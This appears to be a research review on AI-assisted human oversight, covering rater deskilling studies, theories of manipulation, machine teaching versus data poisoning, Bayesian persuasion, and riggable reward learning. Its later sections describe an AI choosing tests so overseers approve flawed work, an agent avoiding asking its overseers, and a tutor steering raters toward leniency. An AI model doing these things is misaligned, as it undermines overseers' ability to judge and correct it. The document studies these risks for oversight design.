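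Xu and colleagues also gave people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers to 122 questions on which it had relatively low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. When the model was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. The help did not leave people worse off on those questions. Their accuracy was 24.6% with it and 19.3% without it, though the difference could easily be chance. The questions were so hard that most people would have been wrong anyway, and sometimes the model's second answer was right.

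Across these studies, the harm from wrong help seems to depend on how well people would have done without it. Unaided people were right on 61.5% of the AI's errors in the DeepMind study, about 36% in Shi and colleagues', and 19.3% in Xu and colleagues'. The first two groups did much worse with some kinds of help, while the third did not. The tasks and displays differed, so this is only a rough pattern, but it suggests that wrong help harms skilled overseers most.

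Xu and colleagues also found that AI help can leave out the question being judged. They had GPT-5-mini divide each item into smaller tasks, pass the uncertain ones to people, and combine the answers. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned it into ten tasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all 17 deception items in the test wrong.

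### Did the DeepMind raters learn from practice?

By the third wave of the DeepMind study, raters had become much more accurate. Without AI help, they were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0% on the uncertain sentences, significantly worse than raters with no help.

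Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. Many raters had taken part in earlier waves, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. All the waves drew on the same sentences, but raters usually saw only a few dozen at a time, so remembering particular sentences is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

A change in who took part could also explain the rise. The researchers opened the third wave to the whole pool of raters and compared each wave's average instead of following the same people over time. If careful raters were more likely to come back, the average would rise even if no one had improved. Raters may also have taken more care. They completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third, although the third-wave figure includes groups with AI help, which slowed people down.

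Another reason to be cautious about practice as the explanation is that Jain and colleagues describe immediate feedback in the introductory quiz, but not on the verdicts that followed. Kahneman and Klein argued that experience builds reliable intuition only when people get clear feedback. Raters can still learn some things without feedback, such as where to search and how to divide a sentence into claims, so practice probably contributed, though we can't tell from these data how much.

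The same uncertainty affects the study's most impressive result. Combining the AI with people who saw its evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for combining it with people who had no help. But the people without help came from the first wave, while those with evidence came from an extra round, held after the second wave and open to anyone who had participated before. When the researchers ran both versions together in the third wave, accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without help. Most of the apparent benefit of evidence could therefore have come from better raters, as Jain and colleagues partly acknowledge.

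Jain and colleagues suggest building assistance that teaches raters as well as helping them. The second wave of their study kept people with different displays in separate groups. Comparing those groups' later unaided scores might have shown whether people who practised with the AI's verdicts learned less than those who practised alone, which would have been a first clue about whether such teaching is needed. Jain and colleagues do not report that comparison.

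## What do evaluators keep when the AI help is removed?

People who judge with AI help often keep little of the improvement once the help is removed, and some studies find that they end up worse. They seem to keep more when they have to use the AI's information to reach their own verdict, or when the AI explains a mistake they were likely to make. The evidence comes from people judging news stories, meals, exercise plans and an AI's answers about climate, and from doctors looking for growths in the bowel. These tasks are closer to an overseer's work than a mathematics exam is, particularly the climate task, since many overseers also assess an AI's answers.

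### Discussing the news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real. Two were real and two were AI-generated. People then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could use web search results, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

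With the chatbot, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, also fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7).

After AI use, accuracy on fake news items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, not simply more trusting. Greater trust should have led them to accept more of the real items too, unless they were already accepting nearly all of them. An overseer who changed in the same way would approve more flawed work without approving more good work.

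However, Rani and colleagues instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the correct verdict on the story in front of them, and to back them up if they were already right. They did not set it up as a tutor to teach people how to judge the next story. People who started with the wrong verdict changed it in 81% of conversations.

The study also had no group that judged the news without AI, so we can't tell whether the AI caused the decline. People judged the last items at the end of a 40-minute session, and by week four they had already sat through two earlier sessions, so they may have been tired or bored. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could have contributed. They suggest that people recovered somewhat between sessions, because accuracy before AI use fell less, but the confidence interval for that smaller fall is too wide to establish a recovery. The safer conclusion is that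 people made large gains with the AI for a month and showed no sign of improvement without it.

Some of them thought they had improved. Rani and colleagues put 18 people in a group that began sceptical and came to trust the AI. One said in the first session that the AI had taught them nothing, and in the last that it had taught them to check whether other sites carried the same story. Another admitted to having been "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the checking. (The researchers use that person as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence, so their groupings deserve little weight.)

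An AI model also sorted the conversations by what the chatbot did in them. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items while using it (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) but better when they judged alone afterwards (0.29). Guiding questions also correlated with higher accuracy before the AI sessions (0.46), while giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy (−0.31). Asking people how confident they were correlated with worse judgment afterwards (−0.42).

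Most of this fits the idea that people learn when they work out the answer themselves. But each correlation is based on only 48 cases, and the researchers examined many kinds of conversation, so a few of the links are probably due to chance. The chatbot was also responding to what people wrote, so those who were already good at spotting fakes may have given it less to correct and more reason to ask questions.

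### Raters who had worked with AI critiques

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) suggests the opposite. In the study, 32 raters with degrees in climate-related fields judged AI answers to 300 questions. They rated their agreement with statements such as "The answer is accurate" from 1 to 5, and identified specific faults when they disagreed. In most rounds they also saw short critiques of the answer by GPT-4, which quoted Wikipedia on matters of substance where possible.

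In 2023 the researchers compared three groups rating GPT-4's answers. The first had never seen AI critiques, the second had seen them in earlier rounds but no longer had them, and the third had them on screen. The table shows the average ratings, with lower numbers meaning harsher verdicts.

| What raters judged | Never saw critiques | Saw critiques earlier, none now | Critiques on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
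| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |
| Neutral tone | 4.35 | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Clarity | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Style | 4.45 | 4.59 | 4.35 |

In the first four rows, raters who had seen critiques earlier kept between half and three-quarters of the extra strictness that raters showed when critiques were on screen. They also reported more faults than raters who had never seen critiques. They had not seen critiques of these particular answers, so they weren't repeating critiques from memory. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters learn from repeated exposure.

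Selection could explain much of the difference between the groups. They contained different people, and the paper does not describe assigning them at random. If stricter or more knowledgeable raters were more likely to return for further rounds, the returning group would have been harsher even if the critiques had taught them nothing. Returning raters had also had more practice, which might have helped them without any AI. They were slightly more generous about clarity and style, so they were not harsher about everything, but raters who simply knew more climate science could easily produce the same pattern.

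Even if the critiques changed the raters, they may not have made them better judges, because no one had established how many faults the answers contained. Bulian and colleagues had told GPT-4 to express disagreement with each statement unless it fully agreed, and some of its complaints were unfair. For example, one answer to a question about how much cows contribute to climate change gave a percentage, and GPT-4 objected that it had left out ways to reduce the emissions, which nobody had asked about. Raters who read many such objections could learn to make them too. The critiques would then have steered them toward harsher ratings without making those ratings more accurate.

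The researchers wrote 30 answers with one known fault each. A majority of three raters caught 60% of the faults without critiques and 77% with them, so the critiques helped while raters could see them. To test whether raters had learned anything, the researchers could have mixed these answers with some faultless ones and shown them, without critiques, to raters who had used critiques before and raters who had not.

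### Explanations without an answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports better-controlled experiments on what people learn from AI advice. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each nutritional fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, was key to three questions. Participants answered the first alone, the second with some form of help, and the third alone again, to show whether they had learned the fact. The researchers randomly assigned facts to types of help, so each participant received every type used in their experiment.

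The table gives the average improvement over the first question as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 50% to 75% correct counts as 0.50. The last column shows how much people learned when the program only told them whether their second answer was right.

| AI help on the second question | People | Improvement with the help | Improvement later, alone | Later improvement after "right or wrong" only |
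|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, but only after people had answered | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than being told whether they were right. A repeat of that experiment with 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both numbers) had the same result. The explanation alone probably taught more because someone who reads "Avocados are a significant source of fat" still has to work out which meal that favours, while someone who also sees the recommended answer can simply choose it.

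The second experiment's result is more surprising. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should have made people think, yet they did not learn detectably more. The program also sometimes marked people's answers right or wrong and then showed the same kind of explanation, which worked well, with a later improvement of 0.35. In both cases people answered before reading the explanation, but they learned for certain that they had been wrong only when the program marked their answers. Otherwise they got a second opinion from an assistant that, according to the instructions, sometimes made mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay closer attention to feedback than to optional advice, or trust human experts more than an AI.

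If certainty is what mattered, a tutor that uses items with known answers has an advantage over an assistant, which can only give its opinion of a new item.

These experiments have limits too. No single experiment compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation, so that contrast relies on comparing participants from different experiments. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer otherwise, which may have affected what people read. The simulated AI was always right. The test in the first experiment typically took six minutes, so it did not measure what people remember the next day. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation alone than those who do not (0.39 against 0.26). Still, the result fits well with the DeepMind fact-checking study, in which evidence without a verdict was the only display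 that significantly raised raters' average accuracy.

### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

An AI that recommends an answer can still teach if its explanation addresses what the person was probably thinking. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025) by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a retired and fairly inactive 62-year-old who wanted more muscle and flexibility, the AI recommended pilates.

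An ordinary explanation listed everything that made pilates suitable for her. A contrastive explanation named resistance training as the choice many people would make and covered only how the two exercises differed: resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. The researchers trained a simple model on other people's decisions to predict the wrong choice people were most likely to make, which amounts to a learner model of the average person.

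The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups and analysed results from 628 of them. Everyone judged five characters alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The table shows the share of correct choices in the final five, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help with the middle 14 characters | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
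| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after they made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the mistake the model predicted | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted mistake did significantly better than those who saw ordinary explanations, by about a third of a standard deviation. They did not do significantly better than those who saw a contrast with a random exercise or with their own choice. This is fairly good evidence that contrast can help, but weaker evidence that the tutor has to predict the right mistake. Modeling each person individually might have helped more, because people's choices varied a great deal.

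Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. The researchers made the AI wrong on about four of the 14 characters, and people followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. On those characters, people with AI help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, the same as guessing, while people without AI chose it 29% of the time. These explanations therefore made people better at judging alone but no better at resisting the AI's errors while it was advising them. This is a reason to use such explanations in practice sessions, where someone has already checked the answers, and to be much more careful about showing them when a verdict counts.

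The gain is also less general than it might seem. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched a scoring rule they had fitted to one exercise expert's rankings, so people may mainly have learned that expert's priorities. The comparison with the group that had no AI probably also overstates the gain a little, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored close to chance in the groups with AI but describe no such rule for the group without it. That would not affect the comparison between types of explanation. As in the news study, people's impressions were unreliable, since how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

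### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Professionals may have more to lose than volunteers because they start with a skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, and AI can flag suspicious spots on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before and some after they began using it routinely. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

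If AI use caused that fall, the loss is serious, because doctors would be missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. But the study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as a source of hypotheses, not proof.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a separate study with more procedures, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They tracked 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

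| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, but they probably kept none of that gain once the AI was removed. The group's average fell by less than half of the gain, but the mix of doctors had changed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, and all three had found relatively few polyps from the start. Even if every doctor had returned to their original rate, this change in who did the work would have raised the group's average to about 36%. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no detectable change from before AI to after it.

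For all 13 doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate of roughly 26 to 32%, compared with 29.7% at the start, so a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in these clinics. However, the two studies counted different things. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI helped doctors find more adenomas of 5 mm or less, and the Norwegian measure leaves out most growths of that size. Doctors who had stopped looking carefully might miss those first. The Norwegian study also had no comparison group, and its doctors used AI for only a limited period before giving it up. The two studies don't settle whether routine use erodes skill, and neither provides evidence that it builds skill.

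### What separates the studies that found learning?

Making people judge first does not seem to be enough for them to learn. Participants in the news study and the second nutrition experiment gave a verdict before every conversation, but neither group showed any benefit. The AI also does not need to be right every time. People learned from an exercise adviser that was wrong on more than a quarter of its cases, but not from a news chatbot that the researchers had tested only on stories it classified correctly.

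A clearer difference is what people had to do with the AI's information. They learned when they had to reach a verdict themselves from an explanation, when they found out for certain that they were wrong and why, and when the explanation addressed a mistake they might have made. They learned little or nothing when the AI gave them a verdict and the reasons for it, or flagged a spot on a screen.

What evaluators learn also has to apply to the next item they judge. A fact about avocados helps with any meal that contains them, and the same few considerations determined the answer for every exercise plan. Even the climate critiques repeatedly identified the same kinds of fault, so raters could learn to look for them. The news chatbot mostly gave people evidence about one story, which helped little in judging the next.

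Another possible explanation is that any form of help would look better on a quick test and worse after a month. The experiments with the clearest learning tested people within minutes, on items much like the ones they had practised, while the news and colonoscopy studies ran for weeks or years. An experiment could settle this by giving one group of raters the news chatbot's kind of help, giving a second group explanations without verdicts, and having a third practise alone, then testing all three on new items on the same later date.

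## What is the difference between teaching someone and steering them?

Teaching and steering both change a person's verdicts, so they can look the same to an observer. The climate raters who became stricter after working with GPT-4's critiques could have been taught, steered or both.

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to distinguish teaching from steering. Two short lessons for a rater who checks sentences about the history of science will help test these proposals. Each lesson has 20 practice sentences, and the tutor marks every one correctly.

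In the pairs lesson, each true sentence is paired with a false one that differs in one detail. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" is true, and the same sentence with 1911 is false. The rater learns to check whether the date matches the event. In the lopsided lesson, every true sentence contains an exact date and every false one is vague, such as "Einstein won a Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity". The rater learns to pass sentences with exact dates, and so passes the false sentence about Curie.

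### Boosts and nudges

In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish two ways of improving people's decisions. A nudge changes behaviour directly. For example, a company may enrol its staff in a pension plan automatically, relying on most of them never getting round to opting out. A boost builds people's ability to decide well. In one experiment they describe, owners of very small businesses learned simple rules, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers. This improved their finances more than standard accounting training did.

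The pairs lesson is a boost, whereas a nudge for raters might be a form that preselects "reject" for any sentence with a year in it. A rater using that form would probably catch the false Curie sentence but would learn nothing about how to check one.

Some boosts work only while someone is providing the help. For example, doctors and lawyers reason better about probabilities when someone expresses the probabilities as counts, such as 8 people in 1,000. Teaching people to convert probabilities to counts themselves is a long-term boost, and in one study the skill had not faded after 15 weeks. An AI tutor would be assisting an overseer if it supplied the counts, and tutoring only if it taught the overseer to convert them.

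Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also offer a practical test. If behaviour goes back to what it was when the intervention is removed, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. They acknowledge that a nudge people meet every day can create a lasting habit, in which case they say the nudge has turned into a boost.

That test is too lenient for oversight, because a change that lasts after the tutor is gone shows that the tutor affected the person, but not that the person judges better. The lopsided lesson also leaves a lasting habit, so it would count as a boost.

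Their definition works better than their test, because trusting exact dates isn't a competence. They also require a boost to be open about its aim and to need the person's cooperation, and few raters would agree to a lesson openly meant to make them trust exact dates. But this protects raters only if someone knows what the lesson does, and a developer who chose the lopsided lesson because it made raters agree with each other more often might not know.

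### Is steering a kind of manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys attempts to define manipulation. In one influential definition, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become aware of.

The lopsided lesson fits this definition, since the rater sees 20 correctly marked sentences and no sign of how the tutor chose them. But good tutoring can fit it too. An adaptive tutor picks each exercise using a learner model that the rater may never see, and schedules reviews for when the rater is about to forget. Manipulation can also be open, as with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. For example, a tutor might keep telling a rater "most of your colleagues passed this one".

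The encyclopedia also quotes a narrower idea from Alan Strudler, that manipulation works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. This does separate the two lessons. The pairs lesson still works if someone tells the rater how the tutor chose the sentences, because the rater can still see why the date matters. The lopsided lesson stops working once the rater knows that the tutor put exact dates only in true sentences.

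Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine, but hardly anything a tutor would do. Even the lopsided lesson works through the rater's reasoning, because the rater notices a pattern and generalises from it. If bypassing reason includes every appeal to feeling, the definition covers too much. For example, a tutor might describe a patient who was harmed after a rater approved a false medical claim, which would appeal to the rater's feelings but wouldn't obviously be manipulative.

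A more useful group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions go wrong, for instance by giving them a false belief or drawing their attention to something less relevant. The lopsided lesson does both. Trickery also includes making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on advice, which a tutor could do by repeatedly choosing practice items that even a competent rater will fail.

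Philosophers disagree about whether the belief a manipulator instils must actually be faulty or must be one the manipulator considers faulty. For oversight, the facts matter more, because a rater who trusts exact dates will pass the same false sentences whether or not anyone meant to mislead the rater. An AI tutor may have no intentions of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps the ones that increase some behaviour. The algorithm could end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

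Michael Klenk's answer is that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. Applied to a tutor, this directs attention to how the developer selects lessons. If a developer keeps whichever lessons raise approval rates or help raters finish sooner, nothing in that process favours lessons that give raters better reasons for their verdicts. (Whether tutors would learn to persuade in this way is a separate, empirical question.)

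### The same equations describe a tutor and an attacker

Computer scientists treat teaching as an optimisation problem. In machine teaching, the teacher starts with a target, such as the correct rule for sorting rocks into three types, and looks for the cheapest set of examples that will lead the learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the problem like this:

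Choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the set of examples, and θ̂ is what the learner concludes from them using its own learning rule. The teaching risk measures how far that conclusion is from the target. The cost might be the number of examples or the effort needed to absorb them, and η is the weight given to it.

Choosing the examples gives a teacher a lot of power. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, to within 0.001. It would need about a thousand random examples. If it chose its own questions and halved the remaining range each time, it would need about ten. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above. The pairs lesson works similarly, because the true sentence and the false one differ only in the detail that matters.

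An attacker can exploit the same power. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting to new emails. An attacker who knows how it adjusts can send emails that shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. This is data poisoning, and the attacker's problem is:

Choose δ to minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, where θ̂ = A(D + δ)

Here D is the data the filter would have learned from without the attack, δ is the attacker's changes to it, A is the filter's learning rule, and θ* is the conclusion the attacker wants the filter to reach. The attacker keeps the changes small to avoid detection, whereas a tutor keeps a lesson short to save the learner's time. Otherwise the problem is the same, and Zhu and colleagues treat poisoning as a special case of machine teaching. In this model, a tutor differs from an attacker in the conclusion they want the learner to reach.

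Honesty does not separate teaching from steering. Every sentence in the lopsided lesson is honest, yet the lesson still steers, and a dishonest teacher can lead someone to the truth. Suppose an AI gets 20% of its dates wrong, but a rater starts out assuming that it gets none wrong. After the rater hears n reports of the error rate, their estimate is the sum of the reported figures divided by n + 1. One honest report of 20% leaves the rater believing 10%. A false report of 40% would instead bring them to the correct figure of 20%. Zhu and colleagues work through the same kind of case with a statistical method that pulls its estimates towards zero.

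Lying takes fewer reports here, since even nine honest ones would bring the rater's estimate only to 18%. But the lie works only if the tutor is right about how the rater learns. A rater who simply believes the reported figure would end up at 40% after the lie, and at exactly 20% after an honest report.

### What this means for learner models

The more accurately a tutor can predict how someone will respond to an example, the fewer examples it needs, whether it is teaching them to judge well or steering them toward a verdict. Improving the tutor's model of the learner therefore doesn't make it safer. Safety depends on who sets the tutor's goal and who can use that model. In particular, the AI whose outputs a rater judges should not have access to the tutor's record of the errors that rater misses.

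Some mistakes in a learner model do more damage than others. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied a teacher that is wrong about its pupil in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*. In their model, the pupil starts with some degree of belief in each of several rules and lowers its belief in a rule whenever an example contradicts it. The learning rate is how much that belief falls each time.

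The teacher's errors about what the pupil believes at the start are fairly harmless. If the teacher aims for a 5% error rate and its estimates of those beliefs are off by up to 20% in either direction, the pupil's error rate will be at most 7.5%. No such guarantee holds if the teacher is wrong about the pupil's learning rate. Devidze and colleagues show that, for any size of error in the learning rate, there are tasks on which the pupil still gets at least half the items wrong. In this worst case, the pupil does no better than someone guessing between two answers.

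The main reason in their experiments was that the teacher misjudged when to stop. They suggest measuring the pupil's actual progress during teaching. Tutors for overseers should do the same, since standard knowledge tracing also relies on an assumed learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues note that learners can learn from fewer examples when they know a teacher is choosing the examples to help them. A rater who trusts the tutor would reasonably assume that a pattern in all 20 sentences was there for a reason. This assumption makes the pairs lesson more efficient, but it also makes the lopsided lesson more effective.

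### Steering a perfectly rational overseer

Steering can work even when the rater draws no mistaken conclusion, unlike in the cases so far. An economic model known as Bayesian persuasion shows this. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagined a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result truthfully to a judge. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, writing on the forum LessWrong, connected their model with the dangers of persuasive AI.

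Suppose 30% of an AI's outputs are acceptable, and an overseer approves an output if it is at least 50% likely to be acceptable. With no further information, each output is 30% likely to be acceptable, so the overseer rejects everything. With a perfect test, the overseer approves exactly the 30 acceptable outputs in every 100.

Now let the AI choose the test. It has to report every result truthfully, and the overseer knows exactly how the test works. The best test for winning approval passes every acceptable output and also passes some share, q, of the flawed ones. When an output passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is acceptable:

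0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The overseer approves if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7q to be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7. At that value, the test passes all 30 acceptable outputs and 30 of the 70 flawed ones, so the overseer approves 60 outputs in every 100.

No test could get more than 60 of the 100 outputs approved, because a rational overseer requires at least half of the approved outputs to be acceptable, and only 30 acceptable outputs exist. More generally, the largest share of outputs the AI can get approved is the share that are acceptable divided by the overseer's threshold. An overseer who required 90% would approve at most about 33 of every 100 outputs, and only about three of those would be flawed.

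For the Curie sentence, a test of this kind might check whether the person, the prize and the year all appear in a reliable biography. True sentences would pass, but so would false ones that mix up real facts. The Curie sentence would pass because the biography mentions both the physics prize and 1911, and the AI could truthfully report that it had passed.

The situation changes when the overseer picks the test. Suppose the perfect test takes too many resources, but another test, such as looking up the year of that prize, passes 90% of acceptable outputs and 10% of flawed ones.

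| Test | Acceptable outputs approved (of 30) | Flawed outputs approved (of 70) | Total approved | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| AI picks the test | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Overseer picks an imperfect test | 27 | 7 | 34 | 90 |

With the AI's test, the overseer is right 70 times in 100, which is no better than rejecting every output unseen. Any output that fails the test is certainly flawed, but the overseer would have rejected it anyway. Only the AI benefits, because it gains 60 approvals.

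Nothing in this example is hidden or false. The overseer reasons perfectly and would reach the same verdicts after hearing why the AI chose that test. Accounts of manipulation as hidden influence, trickery or bypassing reason therefore don't cover this case, and neither does Strudler's narrower idea. A real overseer could easily do worse, because the 60% limit depends on the overseer knowing how often the test passes flawed work. An overseer who wrongly thought the test was perfect would approve everything that passed, however lenient the test was.

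Letting overseers pick the tests is a valuable protection, but tutoring can weaken it. A tutor that teaches raters to look for the person, the prize and the year in a biography has chosen their test. They will keep using it after the tutoring ends and will think they chose it themselves.

### Learning that no one can influence

Another way to rule out steering is to require that nothing the AI does can affect what the right answer turns out to be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise for an AI agent that learns its goal from people while pursuing it.

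Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the child can discover the answer but can't influence it by choosing whom to ask. If the child knows the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this second kind of process riggable.

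The condition they want is that the process be uninfluenceable. Let R be a possible goal, h the history of what the agent did and saw, and μ a possible state of the world. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) links goals to states of the world so that:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds μ

This means the correct goal depends only on which world the agent is in. The agent's actions can give it evidence about which world that is, but they can't change which goal is correct there.

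A weaker condition requires only that the agent's choices leave the expected result unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the agent plays the matching side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the expected result is the same, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, a tutor could leave a rater's overall approval rate unchanged while reversing which outputs the rater approves.

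Influence can also make an agent avoid oversight. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulation of the career example, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" learned never to ask them and pursued the banker's money instead. The agent expected a reward of 4.9 by a calculation that treated the question as open, but it earned −0.1 when judged by the answer its parents would have given.

If an AI tutors a rater and also learns what counts as good work from that rater's verdicts, it has an incentive to make the rater more lenient, because its goal would then be easier to reach. Uninfluenceable learning, in which the AI's actions can't change the goal it is learning, would remove this incentive. But applying it directly to the rater's verdicts would also rule out teaching, which is supposed to change them.

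Armstrong and colleagues suggest a general way to make a process uninfluenceable, by using the answer people would have given if the AI had never acted. Without tutoring, a rater might pass the false Curie sentence, and this method would keep that verdict. It prevents the tutor from influencing the rater's verdicts, but it also preserves all the mistakes the rater would have made without the tutor.

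The condition works better when applied to the answer key instead of the verdicts. Curie won her physics prize in 1903 whatever a tutor does, so a tutor can change a rater's mind about the sentence without changing the standard for judging it. Someone has to make sure the tutor can't change that standard, which is one reason to use items with known answers.

### When the overseer's values are the standard

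Some verdicts have no answer key. A rater might have to decide which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder, or how much risk justifies refusing a request. If a tutor changes what the rater values in these cases, it also changes the standard by which the verdict is judged.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely about AI alignment, worries that even a well-meaning AI could corrupt human values, and that worry applies here. Suppose a developer sincerely wants to help raters think carefully about kindness, and keeps the explanations that raters find most convincing. After many rounds, raters might prefer longer replies full of practical advice, mainly because the case for practical advice is easier to put into words than the case for simply listening. The raters would feel that they had learned something, and perhaps they would have. Good intentions are not much protection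 against this, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, an agent might exploit people's biases and inconsistencies "even accidentally".

People's values also change for good reasons, and a ban on influencing them would rule out moral education. One could ask raters whether they still endorse a change in their values after they learn how the tutor chose its explanations and hear the best case against the change. This would catch some corruption, but it could miss some too, because raters will judge the change by their new values.

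### Doesn't all teaching steer?

Every teacher has to choose what to show first and what to leave out, and a successful lesson moves people towards the teacher's view. One could conclude that teaching differs from other steering only in that we approve of it.

Defenders of nudges similarly argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, the fact that a tutor has to choose some set of sentences doesn't justify choosing the lopsided one.

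The story shows that unavoidable influence doesn't justify every kind of influence, but it doesn't show which kinds are acceptable. It also relies on the man's intentions, which an AI tutor may lack. A better reply is to ask what the person's new verdict depends on. After the pairs lesson, a rater would look up the date of Curie's physics prize and reject the sentence that puts it in 1911. If she had in fact won it in 1911, the same rater would pass the sentence. After the lopsided lesson, the rater would pass it in either case. The pairs lesson influences how the rater checks, but the verdict still depends on the facts.

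This reply is convincing wherever there are facts to check. But the persuasion example shows that verdicts can depend partly on the facts and still mostly serve the AI, so we should also count the overseer's mistakes. A working criterion is that a tutor has taught an overseer if, on new known-answer items judged without the tutor's help, the overseer makes fewer mistakes of one kind (passing flawed work or rejecting good work) and no more of the other. If approvals rise for good and flawed work alike, the tutor has at least partly steered the overseer, whatever it or its developer intended.

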